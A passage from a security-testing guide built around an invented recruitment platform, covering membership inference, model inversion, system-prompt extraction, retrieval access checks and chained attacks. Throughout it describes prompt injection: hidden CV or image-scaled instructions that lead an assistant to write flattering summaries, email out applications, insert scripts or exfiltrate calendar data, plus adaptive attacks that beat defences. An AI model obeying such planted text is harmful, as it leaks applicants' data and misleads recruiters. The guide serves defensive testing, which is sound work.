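Component A can hold few such details. As a rough rule, adding an ordinary record to the training data of a logistic regression moves that record's own score towards its outcome by a fraction equal to the number of parameters divided by the number of records. With 41 parameters and 2,000 applications, the fraction is about 2%, so a successful candidate whose score would otherwise be 0.40 would get about 0.41. To notice the change, an attacker would also have to know that the score would have been 0.40 without the record.

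Some applicants are much more exposed than others. If only one past applicant had a certain certificate, training could fit the certificate's weight to that person's outcome, and their score would change a lot.

#### Measuring the risk

An average can hide these few people, so a tester should measure the attack's true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of people in the training data whom the attack correctly identifies as members. The false-positive rate is the share of people outside the training data whom it wrongly identifies as members.

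Suppose an employer uses one of two attacks on its 500 staff, ten of whom are in A's training data.

| | Broad attack | Selective attack |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 60% | 10% |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members | 60% | 55% |
| Applicants correctly identified | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Other staff wrongly identified | 196 of 490 | About 0.5 of 490 |

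The broad attack is more accurate, but it gives the employer 202 names, of which six are right. The selective attack is on average only slightly better than random guessing, yet the employer could act on its result. The company should therefore report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

The company can measure this well for A because retraining it takes little compute. The tester trains 200 versions of A, each on a random half of the 2,000 applications. Each application is in the training data of about 100 versions and missing from the rest. The tester checks how well the scores distinguish these two groups. Each version leaves out 1,000 applications, so there are 200,000 chances to wrongly identify an application as training data, enough to estimate a false positive rate of 0.1%. The test somewhat exaggerates the risk, because each application has more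 influence on a model trained on 1,000 applications than on one trained on 2,000.

#### Why the test is harder on an LLM

OWASP rates this risk low for generative models, although it also warns that larger models can usually memorise more. The low rating makes more sense given how hard it is for an attacker to tell whether a text was in the training data. Many texts overlap, so an LLM may predict a CV well because its training data included thousands of similar ones. To separate this effect from memorisation, the attacker would want to compare the LLM with a version trained without that CV, but training one is far too expensive for most people.

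A poor choice of test data can also make an attack falsely appear to succeed. If a tester used old web pages as members and recent ones as non-members, the attack might only detect a text's age. The company cannot run a reliable test on B or C without the supplier's list of training documents. If it fine-tuned the LLM on its own applications, it would have a list of members and should run the test.

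### Model inversion

In model inversion, an attacker tries to reconstruct the training data by adjusting an input until the model's confidence is as high as possible. The attacker then treats that input as a guess at what the model learned.

Tramèr and colleagues used model extraction to reduce the number of queries needed to reconstruct faces from a facial recognition model. The model recognised 40 people. An earlier attack had needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one recognisable face, or around 800,000 for all 40. They copied the model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy without querying the original again. A company that dismissed extraction because its model had no commercial value could miss this threat to its data.

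The method suits face recognition because each class is one person. It would achieve little on A, whose only classes are success and failure at interview. The highest-scoring input would describe a fictional candidate with unrealistically strong qualifications.

But someone who knows nearly all the training data can do much more. Suppose an analyst can export every application except one restricted record that the company still used for training. If the analyst also has A's exact parameters, they can calculate two sums over the records they know:

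S₀ = Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)

Sⱼ = Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢⱼ

In the simplest form of training, both sums are zero over the complete data, so the missing record's contributions must cancel the sums over the other records. Its value for feature j is Sⱼ / S₀. If S₀ is −0.6 and the sum for years of experience is −3.0, the missing candidate has five years of experience. The same calculation gives the other 39 features and shows that the candidate succeeded at interview.

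This attacker is unusual, and rounding the parameters would spoil the calculation. Still, the example shows that an attacker who knows enough of the rest of the data can recover a complete record from 41 numbers.

### Disclosure in generated text

A model that writes text can leak data without the attacker having to calculate anything. B might repeat text from the LLM's training data, its system prompt or a document it has retrieved. This can happen by accident when a recruiter asks an ordinary question, so the company should test the system with ordinary questions as well as attacks.

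The OWASP AI Exchange points out that once data is part of a generative model, nobody can enforce the original access rights. This is a good reason not to fine-tune B on past applications. With retrieval, the platform can at least check a recruiter's rights on every request.

For the test, the company can reuse the invented applications from the injection test, each with a unique reference number. It should add some private facts in ordinary words, such as a long illness. B may paraphrase these facts, and a search for exact text would then miss them, so a person or a second LLM has to read the answers.

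If the platform has a filter for sensitive output, the tester should check it separately. Many chatbots display an answer piece by piece as the LLM writes it. A filter that checks each piece alone may miss a reference number split across two pieces. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests splitting the same text at every possible point and confirming that the filter's output always matches its output for the whole text. This test doesn't need the LLM, and it gives the same result every time.

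#### System prompts

A leaked system prompt can help an attacker write better injections. OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications includes such leaks under "Hidden Context Exposure", which also covers any other hidden information about how the system operates.

A tester can put a meaningless marker in the system prompt of a test copy of B, then ask for the instructions in different ways, including translations and encodings. The tester records how often the marker appears and reads a sample of the answers without it, in case B has paraphrased its instructions. The prompt should contain no passwords or access keys, because instructing an LLM not to reveal them is not a reliable control.

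Component C can return only two labels, but even these could slowly leak its prompt. An attacker could hide an instruction telling C to answer "meets" if its prompt mentions a driving licence. The attacker would need to see the label and repeat this for each fact. The job advertisement probably lists the minimum requirements already.

#### Other users' inputs

B could also reveal one recruiter's input to another recruiter if the platform shares memory or cached answers between them. To test this, the tester enters an invented fact from one account and asks about it from another. The tester should also check the logs, because a log that stores complete prompts is another copy of the sensitive data. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends that retrieval logs record document identifiers and hashes instead of the text.

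### Retrieval that ignores access rights

If the search system runs under a single service account with access to everything, it can easily give B documents that the recruiter is not allowed to read. The same can happen if the system splits documents into passages without copying the access rights to each passage.

On the recruitment platform, the tester could carry out OWASP's direct test of the search index under different identities as follows:

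1. Create 20 invented applications, five for each of four departments, and four recruiter accounts that can each read one department's applications.
2. Give each application a unique sentence and add it through the normal upload page.
3. Search for all 20 sentences from each account, using the same search settings as B.
4. Compare the results with the access rights in the application database.

Of the 80 searches, 20 should return the matching application and 60 should not. The 20 permitted searches show that the system can find each application. Without them, the tester might think the access rules had blocked an application that the search had failed to find.

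The test fails if a search returns even one forbidden document, whatever B does with it. The tester then withdraws one account's access and repeats that account's searches, because an old index or cache may still return the documents.

The index can still be stolen from a system that passes this test. Many search systems store each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. OWASP recommends a separate test in which someone with a copy of the index tries to reconstruct the text from the embeddings. The company should not treat embeddings as anonymous just because people can't read them directly.

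Once the search system passes, the tester can ask B the same questions from each account. This checks the other routes by which an application might reach an answer, such as B's memory of earlier conversations. (Sending a document out by email is a separate risk, which the injection test covers.)

### Tests for each asset

| Asset | Component | Test | Measure | The company can drop the test if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
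| Model parameters or behaviour | A | Build a copy from the output that recruiters see | Share of new pairs of CVs ranked in the same order, and number of queries | Only people who already have the parameters can see the output |
| Model parameters or behaviour | B and C | Ask the supplier for evidence | The supplier's results | It has not fine-tuned the LLM |
| Training records | A | Reconstruct a withheld record from the parameters and the other records | Share of features recovered | Everyone who can get the parameters may also read all the records |
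| Presence in the training data | A | Retrain on random halves and compare scores | True-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | Having applied is not sensitive, or everyone who sees scores may read the list of applicants |
| Presence in the training data | B and C | Compare known members and non-members after fine-tuning | The same as for A | It has not fine-tuned the LLM |
| System prompt | B and C | Plant a marker in B's prompt and try to extract it; try to extract facts from C one label at a time | Share of attempts that reveal the marker or a fact | It would be willing to publish the prompt |
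| Retrieval data | B | Query the index directly under different identities | Number of forbidden results, with any above zero a failure | Every user may read every document |
| Retrieval data in answers | B | Ask honest and hostile questions about invented applications | Share of answers that reveal private facts to the wrong user | Every user may read every document, and no answers go to outsiders |
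| Other users' inputs | B | Enter a fact from one account and ask for it from another | Share of attempts that reveal the fact | Inspection confirms that users share no memory, cache or readable logs |

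## Attacks that pass from one component to another

The recruitment company could test A, B and C against a complete list of threats to each and still miss an attack that needs two of the components. Each list is based on assumptions about which inputs an attacker can control. In a mixed deployment, an input that looks safe may depend on another component's output.

For example, if recruiters rely on B's summaries when they record interview outcomes, a stranger with no login can influence what A learns by putting an instruction in a CV. The people who test each component could reasonably miss this. Those who test A consider interview outcomes fairly safe because only employees with a login can enter them. Those who test B know that an instruction in a CV might produce a flattering summary, but they expect it to mislead only one recruiter about one candidate.

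OWASP warns that security conclusions about a model do not automatically apply to the application, retrieval system and tools around it, so the company also has to test the links between components.

### Four links

| Link | What connects the components | Example on the recruitment platform |
|---|---|---|
| Common input | They process the same item when it arrives | One CV goes to A, B and C |
| Output used as input | One reads what another produced, directly or through a person | A recruiter uses B's summary to record an outcome, and A learns from it |
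| Common data | They read or write the same stored records | B looks up applications that are stored with A's scores |
| Common infrastructure or budget | They use the same computing power, request limit or money | B and C use one account with the LLM's supplier |

### Common input: one CV, two checks

An unsuitable candidate normally has to get past both A's cut-off and C's check of the minimum requirements. Suppose a tester rewrites 100 unsuitable CVs and tests them separately against each component. If 20 get past A, 16 get past C and the two results are independent, about three CVs in 100 would get past both (0.20 × 0.16 = 3.2%).

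But A and C process the same CV. If the wording that gets a CV past C also adds the skills that A counts, all 16 could get past both. If the changes that help a CV get past A make it less likely to get past C, perhaps none would. To find out, the tester has to run the same 100 CVs through both components and count how many get past both.

B's summary is not an independent check either, because B reads the same CV. If a recruiter asks B for a second opinion on a high score from A, the candidate may control the answer through text in the CV.

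### Image scaling: an old technique with a new target

A person and a model can also receive different content from the same file. Image scaling is a well-documented cause, and researchers first studied it on predictive models.

Many image classifiers accept only one size of picture, so other software shrinks larger pictures first. The simplest method copies pixels at regular intervals and ignores the rest. Shrinking a picture from 2,240 by 2,240 pixels to 224 by 224 this way uses only one pixel in 100. An attacker who controls those pixels controls the whole small picture, while the other 99% still show a person something harmless. Many other methods average neighbouring pixels, but Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) found in *Adversarial Preprocessing* that common ones give most of the weight to a few pixels, so they have a similar weakness.

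*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) described the attack on the simplest scaling method. In *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019), Xiao, Chen and colleagues automated it for several methods. One of their pictures looked like a sheep to people, but Baidu's image service labelled it a grey wolf with a score of 0.94. They also fooled services from Microsoft, Aliyun and Tencent. Quiring and colleagues point out that the attack would work even on a classifier that resisted adversarial examples, because the picture changes before it reaches the model. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) used the technique to hide poisoned training images from anyone who looked at them at full size.

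In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits used image scaling to hide written instructions in pictures. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) lists successful attacks on Gemini's web interface, programming interface and command-line tool, as well as Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the assistant Genspark. In the command-line tool, a harmless-looking picture caused the assistant to send the user's calendar data to an attacker. The theft also required a connection to the automation service Zapier, with settings that approved every action without asking the user.

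#### How often hidden text leads to harm

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether models read hidden instructions and whether they acted on them. They made 300 pictures with hidden instructions and showed them to four commercial models. An attack counted as successful if the model did not report the hidden text at 512 by 512 pixels but reported it after the researchers shrank the picture.

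| Width and height after shrinking | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels | 5.60% |

The attack was therefore mainly a problem when software shrank pictures severely. The researchers also placed the pictures on web pages that two AI agents visited. The agent running on Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases but took a harmful action in only 4.00%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 30.33% and 3.67%. The baseline pictures led to harmful actions in 2.33% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.67% for GPT-4o. With 300 cases per model, that is a difference of only five or six harmful actions each, and some of the difference could be chance.

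*Chameleon* (2025) reports a much larger effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose decision-making accuracy fell by over 45% in multi-step tasks. A wrong decision is easier to cause than a particular harmful action, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. A tester should therefore state what counts as success before comparing attacks.

In a separate test by Zhao and colleagues, ordinary image processing, such as blurring, barely changed the attack's success rate. Their detector compares a picture with several smaller versions and rejects it if text appears consistently only in the small ones. It reduced the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% when the attack took the detector into account. It rejected none of 110 harmless pictures, although that is a small sample. Like other filters placed before a generative model, the detector is a classifier, so it belongs in the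 evasion tests.

#### What this means for threat lists

An image-scaling attack can cause evasion, poisoning or prompt injection, depending on what the attacker hides and when the system reads it. A company might assign image scaling to the team that tests its classifiers and prompt injection to the team that tests its assistant. The first team would never try image scaling on the assistant, and the second might try only visible instructions. The weakness is in the resizing software, which may not be on either team's list.

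B currently receives text from the parser, so image scaling does not affect it, but it would if the company let B read scanned CVs as images. White text on a white background already creates a similar mismatch between what the LLM receives and what the recruiter sees. In either case, the tester can save the LLM's exact input and compare it with the CV as displayed.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. If shrinking is unavoidable, it advises showing users the version the model receives. It considers the strongest defence to be restricting actions, so that text in a picture cannot trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation.

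### Output used as input

#### From B's summary to A's weights

A recruitment agency could use B to influence A as follows:

1. The agency adds a hidden instruction to a mediocre candidate's CV, telling B to praise the candidate.
2. B writes a flattering summary, and a recruiter invites the candidate to an interview.
3. After a long day of interviews, the recruiter rereads the summary and records a success.
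4. At the next quarterly retraining, A learns from that outcome.

If the agency repeats this with graduates of one college, A may start to favour other graduates of that college, even if their CVs contain no instructions. Fixing B would not remove what A had already learned.

The small classifier from the poisoning example shows how much this depends on the recruiter. It had 20 past applicants from one college, of whom four succeeded. Suppose altered summaries lead to N more interviews with its graduates, and recruiters record a share s of them as successes. The graduates' average score becomes

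(4 + sN) / (20 + N)

Passing 0.5 requires N to be greater than 6 / (s − 0.5), where s is the share of interviews that recruiters record as successes. This is possible only if s is above 0.5. The agency needs an N of at least 13 if recruiters record every interview as a success, 25 if they record 75% as successes, and 61 if they record 60%.

An interviewer who forms an independent opinion can therefore stop the attack, even if B follows every instruction. The company could require recruiters to record the outcome before they can reopen B's summary.

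#### From B's summary to a browser

A program may also use B's output without checking it. Suppose a CV contains an instruction for B to include a script, a small program for web browsers, in its summary. If the platform puts the summary into a web page without treating it as plain text, the recruiter's browser will run the script. The script could then open any application the recruiter has access to. This is cross-site scripting, an old problem in web security, and B's email restrictions would not prevent it.

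The tester can check for this safely by asking for a word in HTML bold tags. If the recruiter's page shows the tags, it treats the summary as text. If it shows a bold word, it interprets at least some of B's output as code, and a penetration tester should find out what else it accepts. The tester should also send the tagged word directly to the page, bypassing the LLM. Otherwise, the page might appear safe only because B happened to leave out the tags.

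OWASP recommends testing links, formatting and blocks of code wherever a browser or another program processes the output. Google describes software in Gemini that blocks images from external addresses, which closes the route that EchoLeak used to steal data. On the recruitment platform, the company needs to check emails from B as well as web pages.

### Common data: A's scores in B's document store

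Shared data can expose both A and B to poisoned records, and it can also let one component leak information from the other. Suppose the platform saves A's score with each application, then copies the whole record to B's document store. A candidate who got B to email them that record would learn their score.

This would undermine the extraction test's assumption that only employees see A's scores. An outsider who knew the features could collect the 41 scores needed to copy A. If one hidden instruction in 50 succeeded and each success revealed one score, collecting all 41 would take about 2,050 uploads, which the company should notice. But one email could contain the scores of several applications, which would reduce the number of uploads.

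B does not need A's scores to summarise a CV, so the company could leave them out of the copy. To check that they are absent, the tester would search B's document store for the score of an invented application. This takes a few minutes, but a test of A's scores or of B's access rules might not include it. The recruiter may be allowed to see the score, in which case the search system would be correct to return it.

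### Common infrastructure: a flood that starves another component

Resource exhaustion can spread between components that have no data in common. Suppose B and C share an account that allows 60 LLM requests a minute. At busy times, B needs 20 and C needs 10. An attacker then uploads 150 fake applications a minute, and each one causes a request to C.

Demand rises to 180 requests a minute. If the supplier accepts a third of the requests from each component, B gets fewer than seven of the 20 it needs, so most of the recruiters' questions fail. The attacker has never logged in or sent B anything. A, which does not use the LLM, continues almost as normal.

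Separate load tests could miss this. B passes at 20 requests a minute, and C passes at 10. The company might accept even the results of a flood test of C if it looked only at C, because candidates can wait until the next day for a result.

A shared budget has the same problem over a longer period. If each check by C costs two cents, 50,000 fake applications use up a monthly budget of $1,000, and B stops working too.

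The company could reserve 30 requests a minute for B. This would protect recruiters but leave honest candidates waiting behind the fake ones, so the company would also need to limit uploads. To test both controls without flooding the supplier, the tester can set a limit of six requests a minute on a test account and send 18.

The tester should also check what the platform does when C fails to answer. If it treats a missing answer as "meets" to keep applications moving, an attacker can get unsuitable candidates past C by making it unavailable. Holding those applications for a person to check would avoid this but would make the queue longer.

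### Research on compound systems

A compound AI system is a pipeline of several models, databases and software tools. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) covers how attackers could combine weaknesses in such pipelines. It draws on 100 papers on attacks against models, 100 known software vulnerabilities, and weaknesses in hardware. Its framework starts with the attacker's goal and access, proposes a chain of attacks, and tries alternatives until one works or time runs out.

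One attack chain combines conventional injection with altered retrieval data. A vulnerability in LangChain, a toolkit for building LLM applications, let attackers inject database commands through a prompt. A remote attacker could use it to plant false information in the documents that an LLM retrieves. A tester might wrongly rule out this attack because ordinary users have no permission to edit those documents.

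The study's main example is an attack that tries to get harmful text from an LLM protected by a filter. In the most successful version, the hardware stage had a 97.3% chance of success, the filter stage 94% and the LLM stage 82%. Banerjee and colleagues multiplied these to get an overall rate of 75%. The overall rates for two other versions were about 57% and 65%.

Those overall rates were calculated, not measured by running the complete chain. The hardware figure comes from earlier research, and the calculation leaves out a preliminary step that disables another component. The attacker also has to run software on the same physical machine as the target. The 75% is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to an ordinary company.

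Multiplying the rates also assumes that success at one stage does not affect success at the next. The assumption matters little when the rates are high. With rates of 94% and 82%, between 76% and 82% of prompts must succeed at both stages, and multiplication gives 77%. It matters much more when the rates are low, as with A and C, where the share could be anything from zero to 16%.

### Testing a chain from end to end

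For an end-to-end test, the tester chooses a harmful outcome, traces every path to it, tests each step and then tests each path as a whole. OWASP similarly advises red teams to choose an attacker's objective and pursue it across different routes and sessions.

#### Choose the outcome

The outcome should be specific enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened. For example, the tester could ask whether an outsider can raise the average score of one college's graduates above 0.5 without improving their qualifications, rather than whether "A becomes unfair", which is too vague.

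#### Trace the paths

The tester works backwards from A's scores, which depend on its features and weights. The weights depend on past applications and interview outcomes. The recruiters who enter those outcomes also read B's summaries. B summarises CVs sent in by strangers, so an outsider could try to influence A's scores through a CV.

The tester then returns to each step and looks for other ways to attack it. For example, a candidate could reword a CV to change the features, or an agency could influence the training data by submitting unusually good candidates. The company should record these paths even if an earlier test already covers them, because fixing one path may leave another that leads to the same outcome.

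#### Test each link

The tester first checks that each control works with ordinary inputs. As OWASP points out, a team that skips this cannot distinguish a control that fails under attack from one that never worked. The tester then tries hostile inputs. For the path through B, the results might look like this:

| Link | Test | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| CV to database | Upload 50 CVs with hidden instructions | All 50 instructions reach the database |
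| Database to summary | Ask B to summarise the 50 CVs | 10 summaries contain unsupported praise |
| Summary to outcome | Have recruiters judge practice interviews with weak candidates after reading a flattering or an honest summary | They record 12 successes in 40 after flattering summaries, and 4 in 40 after honest ones |
| Outcome to A's scores | Retrain a copy of A on invented records in which 30% of the new interviews are successes | The graduates' average score rises but stays below 0.5 |

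The tester writes the flattering summaries for the practice interviews by hand, and so can test the recruiters even if B resists every instruction. This is useful because the supplier may later replace the LLM.

In this example, the attack misleads recruiters but does not achieve the chosen outcome, because they record only 30% of the affected interviews as successes. The company also learns to worry if that share approaches 50%, which could happen if recruiters come to trust B more.

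#### Test the chain

The tester then runs the whole attack on a copy of the platform. The CVs go through the normal upload page, recruiters use B's actual summaries, and the tester retrains A immediately instead of waiting for the end of the quarter.

The result may differ from what the link tests suggest. B's real summaries may be less convincing than those the tester wrote, or a check for duplicate applications may remove some of the records before retraining. If the chain fails, the link tests help show which link failed. If it succeeds even though one link appeared secure, the tester has probably missed a path and should trace the records again.

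## Scoring and comparing the results

The recruitment company now has percentages from many tests, and its managers will want to know which result is worst. They cannot tell from the percentages, as three of the invented results from earlier tests show.

| Result | What the tester counted | Attacker | Effort limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has a robust accuracy of 65% | 200 past applications | A candidate, with edits that the tester found from the weights | Three feasible edits to a CV | Recruiters consider a weak candidate |
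| B emails out a past application in 2% of runs | 50 runs of one attack | A candidate with no login | One upload per attempt | A stranger's application leaves the company |
| Membership inference identifies 10% of applicants, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% | People in and outside A's training data | An employer who can see A's scores | One score per person | An employer learns who has applied elsewhere |

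A high robust accuracy is good, while a high attack success rate is bad. Subtracting A's 65% from 100% does not give a figure comparable to B's 2%, because 40 of A's 70 failures are ordinary mistakes that it makes without any attack. The attack caused the other 30, about 19% of the 160 applications that A had classified correctly. This 19% is still not comparable to B's 2%, which is a rate per attempt, because the tester counted an application as a failure if any combination of the three edits worked. The 10% for membership inference means little without the false-positive rate.

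Attack success rates can be just as hard to compare. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has at least four published rates for prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones, both from OpenAI's own tests. Anthropic reports 3.1% for a single attempt and 20.0% for 15 attempts on Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark. All four may be correct, since each describes a different attacker or amount of effort.

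*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. One published comparison of two jailbreaking methods fails the first condition. It gave success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, but the first method could pick the most promising of 392 answers to each harmful request, while the second got only one answer. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness turned up but no jailbreaking method, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

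The second condition often fails because of the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack has succeeded. If a is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

measured rate = a × (share of real successes that the judge recognises) + (1 − a) × (share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes)

In one of the paper's examples, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

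The problem is worse when real successes are rare. Suppose the company uses a second LLM to look for unsupported praise in B's summaries, and 2% of the summaries contain it. If the LLM flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest, the measured rate will be 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the reported successes will be false. A person should therefore read every reported success and a sample of the reported failures.

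### Confidence bounds and repeated attempts

Suppose the tester uploads a CV with a hidden instruction 60 times and B never obeys it. The true success rate p may still be above zero. If the runs are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If an attack never succeeds in 60 runs, the upper bound on its success rate is about 5%, and with 300 runs the bound falls to about 1%. These are 95% confidence bounds, which means this method sets the bound below the true rate at most one time in 20.

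A few successes also leave a wide range of plausible success rates. B had one success in 50 runs, an observed rate of 2%, but the 95% upper bound is about 9%.

The attacker can repeat the attack too. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each upload has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 uploads has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Even 300 test runs without a success are only mildly reassuring, because the true rate could still be 1%, which would give the attacker a 63% chance over 100 uploads. The tester would need about 5,800 runs without a success to show with 95% confidence that the chance of at least one success in 100 uploads is no more than 5%.

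Willison (2026) commented on a case in which 6,000 injection attempts had failed. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate. Willison still advised against using an LLM in production where an injection could do irreversible damage, since a more sophisticated attacker might get through. The bound doesn't rule out that risk, because it applies only to attempts like the ones in the test.

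The same is true of the zero successes that The Decoder reported for Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of those the agent will meet, the upper bound would be 2.3% of scenarios. But testers write scenarios by hand, so nobody can be sure how well the scenarios represent real attacks.

### When attempts are not independent

The formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance and that one result does not affect the next. Neither is always true.

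An average success rate of 2% could mean that every CV with a hidden instruction works 2% of the time, or that two wordings in 100 always work and the other 98 never do. In the second case, an attacker who uploads one of those 98 wordings 100 times gains nothing.

Published results lie between these extremes. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with its reasoning switched on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same 0.56% chance, at least one would be expected to succeed in about 27 of the scenarios, but the actual number was 13. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures for an older model that show the same pattern. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for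 100.

The company should therefore not calculate the rate for 100 attempts from a supplier's rate for one. It should ask the supplier for both figures, along with the share of scenarios in which any attack succeeded.

Dependence can also make a test look larger than it is. Suppose the 60 failed runs on B came from six wordings run ten times each. If a wording either always works or never works, the tester has in effect made six attempts, and the upper bound is 39%, not 5%. In that case, adding new wordings would help more than repeating the same ones.

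Component A always gives the same CV the same score, but other predictive models vary, particularly if their developers add random noise as a defence. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concludes that such randomness can make a model more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying. Testers need to repeat runs on a classifier with this kind of defence, as they do with an LLM.

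An attacker's chance of success may also change over repeated attempts. It can rise as the attacker learns from failures, or fall if the attempts alert the company, which may then block them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model. Participants did not run out of successful attacks, even on the most resistant models.

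The competition's success rate also depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants could see a model's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate per attempt, 0.5%, but participants attacked it successfully in 13 of 37 scenarios.

### Adaptive testing

A tester who runs a fixed set of attacks measures resistance to those attacks. In adaptive testing, the tester studies the system and its defences, then changes the attack to get past them, as a real attacker could.

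The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, showed the difference in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025. CAISI tested an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the more resistant models, in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent meets a hidden instruction while carrying out a task. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the three simulated environments they were not designed for.

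CAISI next repeated attacks with five different goals 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% for 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded for every goal, so the simple formula again overstates the effect of repetition.

The model in that study is now old, but later work supports the same conclusion. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted content so that the LLM still follows it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as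 1% against this defence and a similar one, but a program that kept rewriting its most promising attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One of its attacks got past the repeated request by presenting the malicious task as a step that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted.

According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), researchers had found similar faults in the evaluations of most proposed defences for classifiers.

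For example, suppose the company responds to the evasion test on component A by flagging CVs that copy whole phrases from the job advertisement. The CV from that test copied the missing skill in this way, so the new check catches it. An adaptive tester then puts the name of the skill into an existing sentence instead. The parser still counts it, the logit still rises to 0.05, and the weak applicant still passes the cut-off. A tester who only uploaded the old CV again would wrongly report that the company had solved the problem.

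Fixed sets are still useful for checking that an update has not brought back an old weakness, but their results depend on which models the attacks were developed against. Anthropic notes that the Gray Swan results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable with those for other models, because participants had developed the attacks partly against that model. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models, while attacks that had worked on the weaker Qwen3 VL never succeeded on Opus 4.5. If the company can choose, it should build its fixed set from attacks that have succeeded against resistant models.

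#### How much effort to allow

Nasr and colleagues give their attacker a lot of computing power to test whether a defence works at all. OWASP's rule of stopping the test where the likely attacker would stop is better for deciding whether the recruitment platform passes, since few candidates would use that much computing power to get an interview. But the company should record where it stopped testing alongside the result. Before buying a defence because of a supplier's figures, it should ask whether the supplier's testers knew how the defence worked.

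Conditions in recent adaptive tests can also make attacks more or less successful than they would be in practice. Anthropic's automated attacker could practise on the test scenarios, which real attackers usually cannot. But it had practised against earlier models, so an attacker trained directly against Opus 5 might have done better. In the public competition, participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

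### Whether LLM tests are harder to interpret

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the change from classifiers to LLMs has made research on attacks less conclusive, because the problems are now less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. If they are right, the company should trust a good result for A more than one for B.

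#### Are the problems less clearly defined?

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it causes a wrong label while keeping changes to the pixels within a set limit, such as 8/255. For a jailbreak, someone has to decide what counts as harmful, and there is no natural limit on what the attacker may write. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests that included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully, which doesn't break the suppliers' rules on any reasonable reading.

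The premise is weaker for prompt injection. Rando and colleagues accept that its goal is often clear, such as making an agent send an email. On the recruitment platform, the attack succeeds if the test mail server receives the application's reference number. Component C is also an LLM, but it outputs one of two labels, so success is as easy to define as for any classifier.

Tests of A, by contrast, depend on the tester's judgement about which edits a candidate could plausibly make. If another tester allowed only one of the three edits, A's robust accuracy would rise without any change to the model. The contrast is therefore partly between laboratory problems and practical ones. Rando and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that LLM security looks harder because researchers have moved from simplified problems to real ones.

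#### Are they harder to solve?

An attacker can use gradients to mislead an image classifier, but gradient methods work poorly on text because it consists of separate words. People still find many of the best text attacks by hand, so it is hard to know whether a tester has found the worst case. For A, the tester can try all eight combinations of the three edits, but B has too many possible instructions to try them all.

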